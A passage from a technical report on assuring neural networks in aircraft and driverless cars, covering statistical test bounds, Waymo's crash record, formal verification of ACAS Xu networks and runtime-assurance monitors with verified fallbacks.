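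Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ for i = 7 to 12, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵,

one sign in 20,000. The last row of the table comes from Hoeffding's inequality, with a margin of half the distance between 10% and 12.4% and a confidence of 99.9%.

The most common reply to pessimism about error rates is that a system tracking an object over several frames can be far more reliable than its network. But the calculation depends heavily on the images being independent, and successive images of one sign are not. For example, a network might miss 9% of images in normal light but 95% when glare washes out the sign, which happens at one sign in a hundred. Its average miss rate would be just under 10%, so it would pass the test. Yet the system would fail at almost every sign with glare, and so at about 1% of all signs, which is 50 times the limit.

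Pai acknowledges the problem but says the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements. To verify them, developers must use realistic image sequences and also check the limit for whole signs. By the rule of three, checking that limit takes about 15,000 signs without a failure, which would require a lot of taxiing but is possible. The figures also leave out false alarms, so Pai considers them too optimistic.

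### Counting evidence from before the test

The rule of three uses no knowledge of the system from before the test. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior distribution, which gives how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. Assessors seldom know enough to justify a whole prior distribution, so they fill the gaps with assumptions. When the test produces no failures, those assumptions can determine the conclusion.

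Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for a single judgement. The assessor states a confidence θ that the system meets an ambitious goal, a failure rate of ε. The method then assumes the worst distribution consistent with that judgement. After a test without failures, the worst case is that the system either just meets the goal or is barely worse than the required rate p. After n miles, the odds in its favour are at least

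θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n),

and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1.

They apply this to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the developer wants its car to be 100 times safer. Under the rule of three, showing that the car is at least as safe as those drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the developer's goal needs only 69 million. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million, so the method can also be stricter than the classical one.

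With 90% confidence and a goal 100 times stricter than the limit, the same formula reduces the 300,000 hours for a major failure condition to about 75,000. For a catastrophic condition, it still gives about 750 million hours.

Much depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simple conventional safety equipment around the network, such as a function that stops the car, because engineers can verify this in the usual way. They would also consider how well earlier systems with similar evidence performed. A figure of 90% would be hard to defend for a network on its own, and a manufacturer has an obvious interest in a high figure.

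The method does limit how far an assessor's optimism can distort the result. Driving without a death, however long, cannot support a stronger claim than the original goal, and deaths greatly increase the mileage required. With 43 fatal events, showing that the rate is 20% below that of human drivers takes about 5 billion miles under the classical calculation and 79 billion under this method, even if the assessor started out 90% confident.

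Evidence from one place also transfers poorly to another unless the assessor is very confident that the second place is no more dangerous for the car. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles in one city, and the company wants to make the same claim for a second. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the car needs 170 million, more than twice the original requirement, because the assessor no longer has strong prior confidence that it meets its goal in the new city.

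### Statistical bounds for less severe failures

When the allowed failure rate is fairly high, testing can provide most of the evidence that a component is safe enough. For a farm vehicle in a fenced area that is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles, Zhao and colleagues require fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles if they start with a strong prior.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing regulation on such bounds. An authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and a statistical tool would then check the system without looking inside it. The tool randomly disturbs an image many times, each time recording the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer, and fits a normal distribution to these values. The fitted curve gives the probability that a disturbance will cause an error. The tool repeats this for a sample of images, averages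 the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error of the average.

On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, where an exact count was possible, the estimates came within 1% of it. They took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. The method is useful if the limit on the probability of failure is a few per cent. But at a probability of 10⁻⁵, a sample of 1,000 disturbances will almost certainly contain no failure, and the estimate then depends entirely on the shape of the curve where there are no data. The method also covers only disturbances of the chosen kind, so adding random noise to summer images does not show how the detector performs in snow.

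### One average for sunshine and fog

An average can hide a situation in which the component hardly works, as it did with glare on the signs. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides the ODD into situations and keeps a separate estimate for each. The authors tried this with a network that detects people and vehicles in street scenes.

| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated share found |
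|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The overall figure looks very precise because it comes from almost 25,000 people, but the network detected only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The method estimates a detection rate of 25% for these conditions, slightly above 5 ÷ 22, because it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, and the range would be wider if several of the 22 people appear in the same image. An engineer can respond by collecting more foggy images or by excluding fog from the ODD. When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, the overall estimate stayed at 65%, but its uncertainty was 21 times as large as in the simple pooled calculation.

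Dividing the data leaves less evidence for each combination. With the 15,625 combinations from the detector's ODD and 100 independent images of each, a combination with no misses has a 95% upper bound of 3% on its miss rate. But if the network missed 3% of aircraft in every combination, about 740 combinations would show no misses by chance. The results also depend on sorting the images correctly. Herd and colleagues found that when they wrongly filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog rose, and it rose fastest where there were few real fog cases.

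### What driverless cars have shown so far

Driverless taxis have produced more operating evidence than any other safety-critical system that relies on learned components. Waymo, the American company that runs most of them, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
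|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Chance cannot explain that difference. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data so that others can repeat it. The comparison has flaws, such as not adjusting for the time of day, but the benchmark would have to be more than ten times too high to cancel the result for serious crashes. Waymo has driven enough miles to show that, on the city streets where it operates, its rates of injuries, airbag deployments and serious crashes as a whole are below the benchmark.

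The data are much less conclusive about deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal events in 271 million miles. Even with no fatal events, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to rule out the human rate with 95% confidence. One or two fatal events would be consistent with a car that is either safer than human drivers or somewhat less safe. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

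The results for less common types of crash are also uncertain. Airbags deployed in nine head-on crashes involving a Waymo car, where 13 were expected, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison leaves out motorways, and the cities in it have no appreciable snowfall. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In the terms used for the detector, the evidence covers one ODD.

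Waymo's record also pools miles from all its software releases, whereas *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. The record is therefore better evidence of how Waymo develops and operates its cars than of how safe the current release is. Because the record covers the whole vehicle, including its conventional software and the remote staff who advise the vehicle in unusual situations, it gives no failure rate for any one network.

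At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million miles represent about 13.6 million hours of driving, roughly 1/220 of the 3 billion hours required under the rule of three for a catastrophic failure condition in aviation. Waymo could collect those hours only because its cars were already carrying passengers. It relies mainly on a safety case to decide whether a release is ready, then uses the crash record to check that decision. The manufacturer of a detector that steers an aircraft would need its evidence before the aircraft carried any passengers.

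## How much can be proved mathematically about a neural network?

Testing examines one situation at a time, which is why the catastrophic limit demands 3 billion flight hours. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many situations at once. In formal verification, engineers choose a set of inputs X and a condition on the output, and try to prove that

for every input x in X, the output N(x) satisfies the condition.

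Developers train and test a network on finite sets of inputs, as *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, but for a safety-critical system they may want certain properties to hold for any possible input. If a proof correctly shows that the network meets a condition for every input in a given set, developers don't need to estimate how often the network violates that condition within the set.

A verification program usually searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition. It may find one, show that none exists (which proves that the condition holds for all of X), or run out of time.

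### Bounds for two pixels

The invented detector with a two-pixel camera is small enough to verify by hand. Network A reports an aircraft if its score, unit 1 + unit 2 − 0.5, is above zero, where unit 1 = f(x₁ − x₂) and unit 2 = f(x₂ − x₁). A storm cloud darkens both pixels, so one sensible property to check is that the score stays at or below zero whenever x₁ and x₂ are both between 0.8 and 1.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network layer by layer. The difference between the pixels ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. Since f turns negative values into 0, each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the property holds for every such cloud. For Network B, which passed three tests with full coverage, the same method gives a score between 1.1 and 1.5, so it reports an aircraft for every such cloud.

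If the pixels can instead vary between 0.6 and 1, each unit of Network A lies between 0 and 0.4, and the upper bound on the score rises to 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. The proof fails, although the property is still true. Unit 1 reaches 0.4 only if the left pixel is much darker, and unit 2 only if the right one is, so they can't both reach 0.4 at once. The bound misses this because it uses each unit's range separately. In a deeper network, each layer starts from the overly wide ranges of the layer before, so the bounds usually get looser with depth.

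Splitting the problem into cases repairs the proof. If the left pixel is at least as dark as the right one, unit 2 is 0 and the score is at most 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The other case gives the same answer. But every unit whose sum could be positive or negative may need such a split, and n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is a 91-digit number for 300 units. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) says this exponential growth limits the use of general-purpose solvers on networks.

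Another remedy is to bound each unit by a straight line instead of a fixed range. For z between −0.4 and 0.4, f(z) never exceeds 0.5z + 0.2. Adding the bounds for the two units gives

score ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1.

The pixel values cancel, and the bound is exact without splitting. This seldom happens with larger networks. The best current tools compute line bounds first and split only the cases the bounds leave undecided.

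### Why ACAS Xu has 45 networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, became the standard test case for these methods. Its designers precalculated a score for every possible advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw calculation fills hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version of the table with about 180 times fewer entries exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

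Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table. They used 45 small networks because several small networks are easier to make accurate than one of the same total size. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until closest approach. Each has 300 units and about 13,000 weights. It receives five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn.

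Because these inputs have a physical meaning, people can use them to write properties the network should satisfy. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses ten. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Another requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and coming from the left. The paper's solver, also called Reluplex, first solves the linear part of the problem and postpones each either-or decision until it is unavoidable. The solver could handle networks ten times as large as earlier tools could.

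Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 questions. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now answered all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Each failure comes with a counterexample, which gives engineers an exact situation to examine, though the network is not necessarily dangerous because the property may be too strict.

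### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, not a sequence of them. If a network advises a left turn, a right turn a second later, and then another left, without ever advising "clear of conflict", the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder.

To rule this out, closed-loop verification models the movement of both aircraft. The tool starts with a set of possible positions and finds every advisory that the network might give there. It then calculates the set of positions the aircraft could be in when the next advisory is due, and repeats this until the encounter is over. If none of these sets contains a near collision, the system avoids one from every position in the first set.

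Christensen and colleagues report that in 2019 Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer proved avoidance properties of this kind for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems. HCAS advises on turning, and VCAS advises on climbing or descending.

The number of cases also grows exponentially in closed-loop proofs. When a set of positions straddles the border between two advisories, the tool has to follow both, and ten such borders in a row give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. Merging branches saves time but enlarges the sets until they include near collisions that could never happen. A 2023 comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, summarised by Christensen and colleagues, found no tool that was both complete (able to settle every question, given time) and scalable. The result also depends on how the pilot is modelled, so a proof that assumes pilots follow advisories instantly does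 not cover a pilot who takes five seconds to react.

### Size and speed in 2026

The competition ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table shows its results on six groups of networks.

| Network | Weights | Average time limit | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
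| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its 18 questions allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny but contain operations much harder to bound than f. (Another tool reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose false proofs, and the same tool gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.) The transformer and 100-class sets also exclude images that were easy to verify, so these figures understate the success rate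 on ordinary images.

Splitting cases makes a large difference even on small networks. A deliberately simple entry that used line bounds without splitting proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties.

An object detector in the competition comes closest to the aircraft detector of the running example. For 66 of 72 images, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one box would still mark the right object after any small change to the pixels. These images measure 52 by 52 pixels, while those from the aircraft detector's camera are 4,000 pixels across. The proposers had also replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

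Verification tools also contain errors. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, which could be a false proof or a missing or invalid counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and gave no incorrect answers in the main track. EASA wants a tool to be qualified if people rely on its output without checking it, which would be hard for large programs that change every year. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to output its proof. A separate, simpler program could then check the proof, and only that program would need to be qualified.

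### No formula for an aircraft

The largest obstacle for the camera-based detector is specifying the property to be proved. For ACAS Xu, "straight ahead and approaching" translates into ranges of angle and speed, but there is no similar definition of the images that contain an aircraft.

For image networks, researchers therefore usually prove local robustness. They take an image x⁰ that a person has labelled, allow every pixel to change by at most ε, and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same:

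N(x) = N(x⁰) for every x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

In the competition, ε is often between 1/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range. Such a proof guarantees that no search, however clever, will find a faint pattern within that limit that changes the network's classification, but the guarantee covers only variations of that one image.

With 256 shades of grey and ε = 1/255, each pixel can take up to three values. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the proof therefore covers up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, far more than any test could. These are still less than 1 in 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ of all possible images. Proofs for the neighbourhoods of summer images do not cover a glider over snow. And if the network misses the aircraft in the original image, the proof shows only that it also misses the aircraft in every image in the neighbourhood.

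Training a network for robustness can also reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained so that tools could verify them, on small photographs in ten classes. The standard-width network trained for changes of 2/255 classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and the proof succeeded for 66.0%. The one trained for 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

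To cover larger changes, some researchers put a second network in front of the one being checked, a generator that draws images from a few numbers. In one competition problem, the generator draws a view of a taxiway using four numbers, which are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that vary the surroundings. The combined network therefore has four inputs instead of thousands, and α,β-CROWN resolved all 60 questions about whether the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula. The result covers positions that nobody photographed, but it applies only to images that the generator can draw. Someone then has to show that the generator is realistic, and realism is another property of images that has no written definition.

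Networks that process measurements are better suited to proof. For a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts, engineers at Collins Aerospace specified properties such as the expected output range for given input ranges. They could also require the estimate to move in only one direction as certain readings increase.

### Proofs about exact numbers

Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's processor rounds. Consider a unit that adds 10,000 products of 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic. Each addition can be wrong by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the running total, which climbs to 100. In the worst case the errors add up to about

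6 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 10,000) ≈ 0.03.

Most of the errors usually cancel, but a proof can't rely on that. If the exact score is always below −0.1, an error of 0.03 can't make the computed score positive. If the proof only shows that the exact score is below −0.001, the same error could make the computed score positive, and the detector would report an aircraft that the proof had ruled out.

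The competition's judges faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it with an input just outside the limits, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the judges allowed no tolerance on the input and recalculated every output with one fixed version of the software. They put counterexamples whose output met the conditions only to within 0.0001 in a separate category, and did not penalise tools for claiming a proof that these counterexamples contradicted. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on an input very close to a boundary may still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

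A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a proof about the trained model applies to the installed one, even if the conversion left every weight unchanged. The manufacturer can ask for a margin larger than the worst rounding error, or use a tool that accounts for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, claim that it does so for calculations on an ordinary processor. Rounding in the verifier itself also matters. Katz and colleagues, for example, used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex to make it fast enough.

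### A network with a list of its mistakes

A safety net avoids much of this difficulty. Developers run the network on every entry of the original table and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if the situation is not on it. Even an inaccurate network is then safe to use, in the sense that the system matches the table at every entry, though it needs a longer list.

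Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS. The table gives their results. The number of exceptions and the last row are calculated from their figures.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the table | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
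| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Best advisory for every situation, one byte each | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both systems fit into 512 megabytes and answer in under a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, while collision-avoidance systems of this type need one answer per second. Christensen and colleagues also argue that a safety net meets several of EASA's hardest objectives. The generalisation gap, for example, is zero because the developers have checked every situation in the table and there are no new ones.

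The saving in memory is less convincing. The paper compares its results with a 4 GiB table, but that table belongs to a much larger system. HCAS and VCAS round every situation to the nearest table entry and issue only the best advisory, so a plain list with one byte per entry would give the same advisories. As the last row shows, this list would take less space than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but the plain list would take only 17.4 MiB with two advisories packed into each byte.

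Compression would matter for the real ACAS Xu, for which the paper estimates 1.2 billion situations for each part of the system. If the networks were again wrong in 0.35% of them, and each exception took 13 bytes, 40 parts would need about 2.2 gigabytes, more than four times the available memory. The paper presents its figures as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for the certified system.

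The guarantee also holds only at the table entries. HCAS stores directions in steps of 9 degrees, so an intruder 5,000 feet away may be up to 390 feet to one side of the position that the system uses. An earlier safety net, from 2021, covered the positions between entries too. Its developers divided the space of situations into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network throughout each box, but only for one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of speeds.

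"100% correct" here means that the system matches the table, so any bad advice in the table remains. A safety net also requires a complete table of right answers, which the camera-based detector lacks. Its manufacturer can prove local robustness around chosen images, but to guarantee how the aircraft behaves, the manufacturer needs to verify something simpler than the network, such as a monitor that limits what the network can do.

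## Can a simple monitor make an unproven component safe to use?

In runtime assurance, a verified monitor checks an unproven component during operation and switches control to a verified fallback before the system becomes unsafe. With this design, the manufacturer of the aircraft detector would need its strongest evidence for the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which can all be ordinary software.

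### Sorting with a program nobody trusts

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the idea, which he named Simplex, in a 2001 article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), he explains it with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or alter any item. A checker then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

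This works because checking a sorted list is easier than sorting one. A command that steers a vehicle often can't be checked this way, because nobody can say whether it is the right command. Sha's solution is to accept any command, even a clumsy one, that leaves the vehicle in a state from which the fallback can still recover, and to reject all others.

Aviation used this principle before anyone proposed it for neural networks. Sha's main example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the limits in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. Sha also mentions flight guidance software certified only to level C that gives commands to a level A autopilot.

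The developer has to verify that faults in the unproven component cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that both always run on time, and that both work correctly under every fault the design assumes. For example, a neural network that shares memory with its monitor could overwrite the value the monitor checks the network's output against.

The standards body ASTM published the arrangement as a standard practice for uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe it as an alternative certification strategy for functions that developers cannot assure before use. They also note that the standard sets no requirements for when or how to switch, so each developer has to work that out.

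### The last safe moment to switch

The fallback must be able to keep the system safe from any state in which it takes over. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this condition using a set S of states. From every state in S, the fallback must have a safe action that keeps the system in S. The system then stays safe if it starts in S and the monitor blocks every command that would take it out of S.

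Take a vehicle that travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback is to brake at 3 m/s², and the brakes take hold after 0.5 seconds. It needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres.

A monitor that switches at 45 metres can switch too late. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, it may measure the obstacle at just over 45 metres and not switch, and by the next check the vehicle is 1.5 metres closer. The monitor therefore has to switch at 46.5 metres.

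Even this figure is correct only if the vehicle holds its speed until the brakes work. If the learned component can accelerate at 3 m/s² during those 0.6 seconds, the vehicle reaches 16.8 m/s and needs about 56.6 metres. The switching distance has to allow for the worst command the component could give during that time.

The designers also need a rule for giving control back. If the learned component regains control as soon as the distance exceeds the limit, the system may switch back and forth several times a second. Requiring a larger distance for the return prevents this. The monitor might take over at 57 metres, for example, and give control back only at 70.

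Finding the set S may be the hardest part of the work when the fallback is complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. Before passing on a command, the system checks that the fallback has a complete plan for staying safe after that command, and stores the plan. If a later check fails, the system carries out the last plan that passed. The fallback can therefore be an unverified program, even another neural network, but the checks need an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

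### Failures that blind both

The attraction of a monitor is that it seems to multiply small probabilities. Suppose a learned component produces an unsafe output once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one unsafe output in 10,000. If these misses are independent of whatever caused the unsafe output, and the fallback always works, the combined rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is the limit for a hazardous failure condition. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without an unsafe output and 30,000 successful trials of the monitor would support the two figures. Showing 10⁻⁷ directly would take 30 million hours.

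Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe outputs happen in conditions that also blind the monitor, such as dense fog. The rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour,

about a hundred times higher. A better monitor hardly helps. If it missed only one in a million of the other unsafe outputs, the total would still be 10⁻⁵.

If the same component produces one unsafe output per 1,000 hours, the monitor can miss at most one in a million, for any reason, to meet the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To demonstrate this, testers would have to see the monitor catch 3 million unsafe outputs in a row. That would take 3 billion hours, as many as they would need without a monitor. They can create unsafe outputs deliberately and much faster, but then they choose the causes, and a cause that nobody thought of is the most likely to defeat both the component and the monitor. The evidence that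 the two fail independently therefore has to come mainly from the design, for example from the use of different sensors and methods.

The same reasoning applies to a second network that checks the first. Suppose each network misses 2% of aircraft. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same aircraft only 0.04% of the time. But suppose both teams trained on summer images, and both networks miss every aircraft over snow, which accounts for 1% of encounters. In the other encounters each misses 1%, independently of the other. Both then miss

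0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01² ≈ 1.01%

of all aircraft. The second network has cut the misses by half, where independence would have cut them by a factor of 50.

Conventional software has the same problem, even when separate teams write each version. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which they ran a million tests on 27 independently written versions of one program. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Bansal and colleagues say that correlated faults are common in learned components, and recommend using different algorithms or kinds of sensor rather than copies of the same one.

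### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) distinguishes monitors by what they check. The examples and limits in the table apply these distinctions to the aircraft detector.

| What the monitor checks | Example | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The network's input | The image is darker than any training image | A normal-looking image that the network gets wrong |
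| The network's internal state | The active units form a pattern that went with errors in testing | An error with an ordinary pattern |
| The network's output | A marked aircraft jumps a kilometre between two images | An aircraft missed in every image |
| The state of the whole system | The autopilot banks too steeply | A collision course flown within all limits |

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace demonstrated monitoring of the whole system on a taxiing aircraft. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, and this estimate guided the steering. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance. One used GPS, another searched the image for the painted line with ordinary computer vision, and the third used acceleration measurements. The system relied on whichever monitor had the best confidence estimate at the time, and commanded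 the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt.

Slowing down gives the vehicle more time and shortens its stopping distance. At 5 m/s, the vehicle in the braking example stops in under 7 metres instead of 45, so its fallback works from far more positions. Slowing down also avoids some unnecessary stops, which is important because an aircraft standing on a runway is a hazard to others.

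The team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), by Cofer and colleagues, presents this as showing how such technologies could ensure safe operation. Cofer's slides give no rate of missed or needless interventions, so the work supports the design but provides no numbers for the calculation above.

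Monitoring an aircraft's position requires much less accuracy than steering, so monitors that know roughly where the aircraft is may still steer it poorly. An aircraft with wheels 10 metres apart, centred on a runway 45 metres wide, has 17.5 metres to spare on each side. A position estimate that is wrong by three metres would make for poor steering, but a monitor could still use it to stop the aircraft before it leaves the runway.

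*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration that is closer to the steering version of the aircraft detector. A neural network planned how to avoid another aircraft, and a conventional planner prepared a backup. The runtime assurance software predicted where both aircraft would go under each plan, assessed whether they would stay well clear of each other, and selected a plan. The demonstrations included a defective network and a moving storm cell. However, the other aircraft broadcast its position, so no network had to find it in an image.

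Other teams have flown similar arrangements on drones. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests in which the runtime assurance ran independently of the unassured autopilot and could start an emergency action automatically or through the pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes drone tests of networks trained to inspect spacecraft.

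The best-known system in regular service guards against mistakes by a human pilot. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters continually predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by the last moment, for instance after losing consciousness in a hard turn, the system does so itself. The US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration, but a count of rescues does not show how often the system failed to act or acted needlessly. The task also suits a simple monitor unusually well, because the terrain is fixed and mapped before take-off.

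### A second way to detect obstacles

In these systems, the monitor has an independent source for the positions it needs to check, such as GPS, a broadcast or a map. Gliders often provide no such source. A monitor then has to detect the glider itself to discover that the camera-based detector missed it. If a simple, verifiable program could do that from the same image, the network would be unnecessary. Cofer asks whether developers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. For perception, that depends on whether they can keep the system safe by performing an easier task than the learned component does.

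Bansal and colleagues build on such a task for cars, in an architecture called Perception Simplex. The car's network detects and classifies obstacles. Its monitor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric program that only determines whether an obstacle is there. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it detects a 60-centimetre obstacle from up to 40 metres away. The vehicle in the braking example must then stay below about 13.8 m/s, because at that speed it needs 40 metres to stop, including the distance it covers between checks. For a 40-centimetre obstacle, the guaranteed range is 20 metres and the speed limit drops to 9.3 m/s.

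Perception Simplex brakes the car to a full stop whenever the network misses an obstacle that the monitor classifies as critical. The monitor has no lane information, so it also stops the car for harmless objects beside the road. Synergistic Simplex gives the monitor the lane positions estimated by the car's network. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and does not react to the rest.

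Bansal and colleagues tested three systems in a driving simulator, in clear weather and without traffic. To make the network miss an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle in place. They ran each system ten times in each situation.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
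|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

None of the systems hit the obstacle in the next lane. Completed routes took about 10.5 seconds with the network alone and just over 15 seconds with either monitor. In a separate simulation, the monitor sent the missed obstacle's presence to the car's planning software in time for the car to change course, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

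Ten runs without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about 26%, so the safety claim depends on the proof. The proof assumes that all obstacles are stationary and that no sensor fails. It allows the monitor to use only outputs that are independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither function feeds the other. But a lane detector and an obstacle detector that are independent in this sense can still process the same camera image, so glare could affect both. If the network then misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, the car may only coast towards the obstacle when it should brake. The paper excludes such double faults from its guarantee and shows that the risk is then at least as high as with Perception Simplex. It argues that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. That is reasonable, but the new link allows a single cause to disable both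 the network and its monitor, which is the source of the 1% in the earlier calculation.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

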